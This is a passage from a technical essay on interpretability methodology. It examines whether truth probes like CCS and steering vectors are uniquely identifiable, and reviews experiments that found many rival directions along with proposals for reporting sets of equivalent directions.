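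Restarting CCS from different random values had not revealed these rivals. Roger found that ten runs on the same dataset gave roughly the same direction, but the standard was loose, since Roger counts a cosine of 0.4 (an angle of 66 degrees) as quite high in 1,024 dimensions. The constraint forces the optimiser to look beyond the directions where it tends to end up after a restart. Similarly, agreement among the five methods that Tigges and colleagues compared for sentiment does not replace a search for other directions.

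### Twenty directions or one feature?

Burns replied that the original paper had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and asked whether the 20 probes were functionally different. Two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space can have many separating planes. For example, suppose 20 coordinates of the activation vector all equal 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The 20 axes are perpendicular and each classifies perfectly, but they all measure the same feature.

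Comparing the probes' answers question by question would help settle this. Two probes that are each 91% accurate will agree on about 84% of questions (0.91² + 0.09²) if their errors are independent, and on every question if they make the same errors. Roger didn't report this comparison.

Roger found that ablating the difference in means reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like direction. But equal class means defeat linear probes for any two-class property (see the section on ablation), so we can't infer from this result how many features there are.

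### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth either. Any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of words, defines a function h that is 1 if the property holds and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so its loss is zero. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If we replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever the probe's answer disagrees with h, the probe then classifies by h, and a symmetrised version of the loss stays the same.

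Farquhar and colleagues note that these theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute h, or that training would find it. With little data, though, a linear probe can come close to h. By the same counting argument as for shuffled labels, a probe on 1,024 activations can fit almost any labelling of about 500 questions. Roger also found signs of overfitting. The loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by always answering 0.4.

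In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, to the end of film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Two standard unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, mostly classified the prompts by the added word. So did CCS in many of its 50 runs. Those runs differed only in their random starting values, so in this case restarting CCS was enough to reveal a competing direction.

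When the prompt instead included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion. They may not have detected the opinion itself, because a probe could get the same result by detecting whether "positive" or "negative" occurred twice.

Farquhar and colleagues planted these distractors, and the same methods classified sentiment well with ordinary prompts. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the methods pick out whichever feature is most prominent, and on a convenient dataset that feature may be the right answer. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than independent methods with their accuracies would. PCA doesn't use consistency, so the consistency loss probably contributes little to CCS's results.

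*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair CCS, explains why subtracting the means isn't enough. The subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the words "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

### More than 800 vectors that make a model write code

In 2024, a researcher reported a much larger set of alternatives to a steering vector. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 2,048 activations per token, write code. The researcher then used gradient descent to search for other vectors that, when added at layer 8, had the same effect on the activations at layer 16, with each new vector perpendicular to all the previous ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, and the effect carried over to other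 types of prompt.

One commenter suggested that there is a single true code direction, d, and that every vector in the set has a cosine of about 0.3 with it, since a high-dimensional space has plenty of room for such vectors. Bessel's inequality rules this out. If v₁, …, v_m are perpendicular unit vectors and d is any unit vector, then

(v₁·d)² + … + (v_m·d)² ≤ 1.

The cosines between a unit vector d and m mutually perpendicular vectors are d's coordinates along m perpendicular axes, so their squares add up to at most 1. If every cosine is at least 0.3, every square is at least 0.09, so m is at most 1/0.09, which allows 11 vectors whatever the dimension of the space. For 800 perpendicular vectors, the squared cosines average at most 1/800, so the cosines average at most 1/√800, or about 0.035.

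A second commenter made essentially this correction, but allowed the vectors to be slightly off perpendicular, with cosines of up to 0.01 between them. That gave a limit of 23 vectors, but the derivation counts each pair once instead of twice. Fixing this lowers the limit to 12.

The first commenter accepted the correction, but a weaker form of the idea is still possible. A long vector can push the activations a long way along d even if its cosine with d is small. The new code vectors had lengths of around 20, so a cosine of 0.035 would give a push of 0.7 along d. The original vector, with length 7, would need a cosine of 0.1 to push as far. The component of each long vector orthogonal to d would have to have very little effect, which is possible because models are insensitive to many directions.

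The average of the first 20 vectors produced no code, which was confusing because its component along d equals the average of theirs. A third commenter pointed out that the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of 20/√20, or about 4.5, and that individual vectors had already failed to produce code when the researcher shortened them to 7. The averages did produce code after the researcher scaled them back up.

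The scaled-up average pushes about 4.5 times as far along d as a typical member, so its success is consistent with a single direction. But if only the push along d matters, the shorter average's failure is not consistent with a single direction. A nonlinear effect is probably also involved.

Another commenter proposed a better test, which would start the search from a supervised estimate of d, such as the difference in means between code and prose. Vectors perpendicular to d have no component along it, so if d is the only direction that matters, the search should find far fewer rival directions.

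The 800 vectors show that more than one direction can make this model write code. Only one direction may work at length 7, because the vectors that the researcher shortened to that length stopped working. But the search didn't penalise length, and one that did might have found shorter vectors that work. A claim that only one direction works therefore has to specify the steering strength, either as the vector's length or as a KL divergence on neutral prompts.

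### Two pathways to the same output

Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when several explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because every explanation predicts the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. Its output Y is 1 if either node is 1 and 0 otherwise, so Y always equals X.

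If we test the explanation "only A matters" by fixing B at 0, the output is still correct for every input. The same is true if we test "only B matters" by fixing A at 0. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between them, because they are equally simple and the network treats A and B identically.

Setting each node to 1 separates the explanations. The table shows the actual and predicted outputs when X is 0:

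| Intervention | Network | "Only A" | "Only B" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 rules out "only B", and setting B to 1 rules out "only A". Only "both" predicts every output.

Two perpendicular directions, A and B, can carry the same concept in such a way that steering along either one changes the output, but ablating either one alone changes nothing. A researcher who has found A and steers with it successfully has no reason to reject the hypothesis that A is the only such direction, because the intervention that would refute it acts on B. To find B, the researcher has to search for rival directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit, but that in large networks nobody knows in advance which interventions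 will distinguish between them.

### Are steering vectors identifiable?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a steering vector can't be uniquely determined from its effects on behaviour. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the logits by approximately Jv, where the matrix J gives each logit's sensitivity to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the later layers ignore the third of three activations, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically, although the angle between them is 79 degrees.

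The algebra is correct, but it requires a v₀ that has no effect on the model's output for any prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that many such vectors exist because the activations on 200 prompts vary along relatively few dimensions. They acknowledge that they didn't check this against J itself. Pushing activations along a direction can affect the output even if they seldom vary along it.

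Their main experiment adds a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector in a Llama and a Qwen model. Ratings of five traits, such as formality and politeness, barely change. But the sum still contains the whole steering vector, so this tests whether steering tolerates noise, not whether another direction would work without the original vector.

The logits in Venkatesh and Kurapath's appendix also show that the added vector affects them. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the logits a distance of 43.7, and adding a random vector of equal length moved them another 40.9. The paper still counts this as evidence of equivalence because replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further, by 57.8, which makes the ratio 0.71. But replacing the vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the expected ratio is 1/√2,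 which is also 0.71. The Qwen results are therefore close to what we would expect if the random vector moved the logits as much as the steering vector did.

Another experiment compares two real alternatives, the difference-in-means vector and the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait ratings were similar. This would be good evidence against uniqueness only if both vectors worked, because two vectors that did nothing would also give similar ratings. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a reason for caution about a related method, PCA on the differences between contrast pairs. In its illustrative example, the first component is nearly perpendicular to the direction along which the behaviour varies.

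Direct searches for more directions provide better evidence. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent refusal directions where earlier work had reported one. They also showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other under intervention.

### Claiming a set of directions

Researchers can make a more defensible claim by reporting a set or subspace of equivalent directions and describing the search that failed to enlarge it. For example, they might report that three perpendicular directions steer about equally well at the same KL divergence, and that 50 further searches among directions perpendicular to all three found none with more than a quarter of their effect. Readers can then judge how thorough the search was. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends reporting the whole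 class of explanations that fit, instead of an arbitrary member.

A search for rival directions selects the best of many candidates, so the researcher should score the winner on new data and, for a probe, repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. A positive control can show whether the search would have found a rival if one existed. For a readout, the researcher can copy each activation vector's projection on the known direction onto a random perpendicular direction, and check that the search recovers the copy. Some of the searches should only limit the cosine with the known direction, to 0.5 for example, because requiring rivals to be exactly perpendicular would exclude a direction at 60 degrees that works just as well.

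Sometimes even a set of equivalent directions is the wrong description of a behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering works better when the differences from individual contrast pairs point in similar directions. When they don't, their average is likely to be a poor approximation to the behaviour, and a search may find other directions that work as well only because the original was easy to match.
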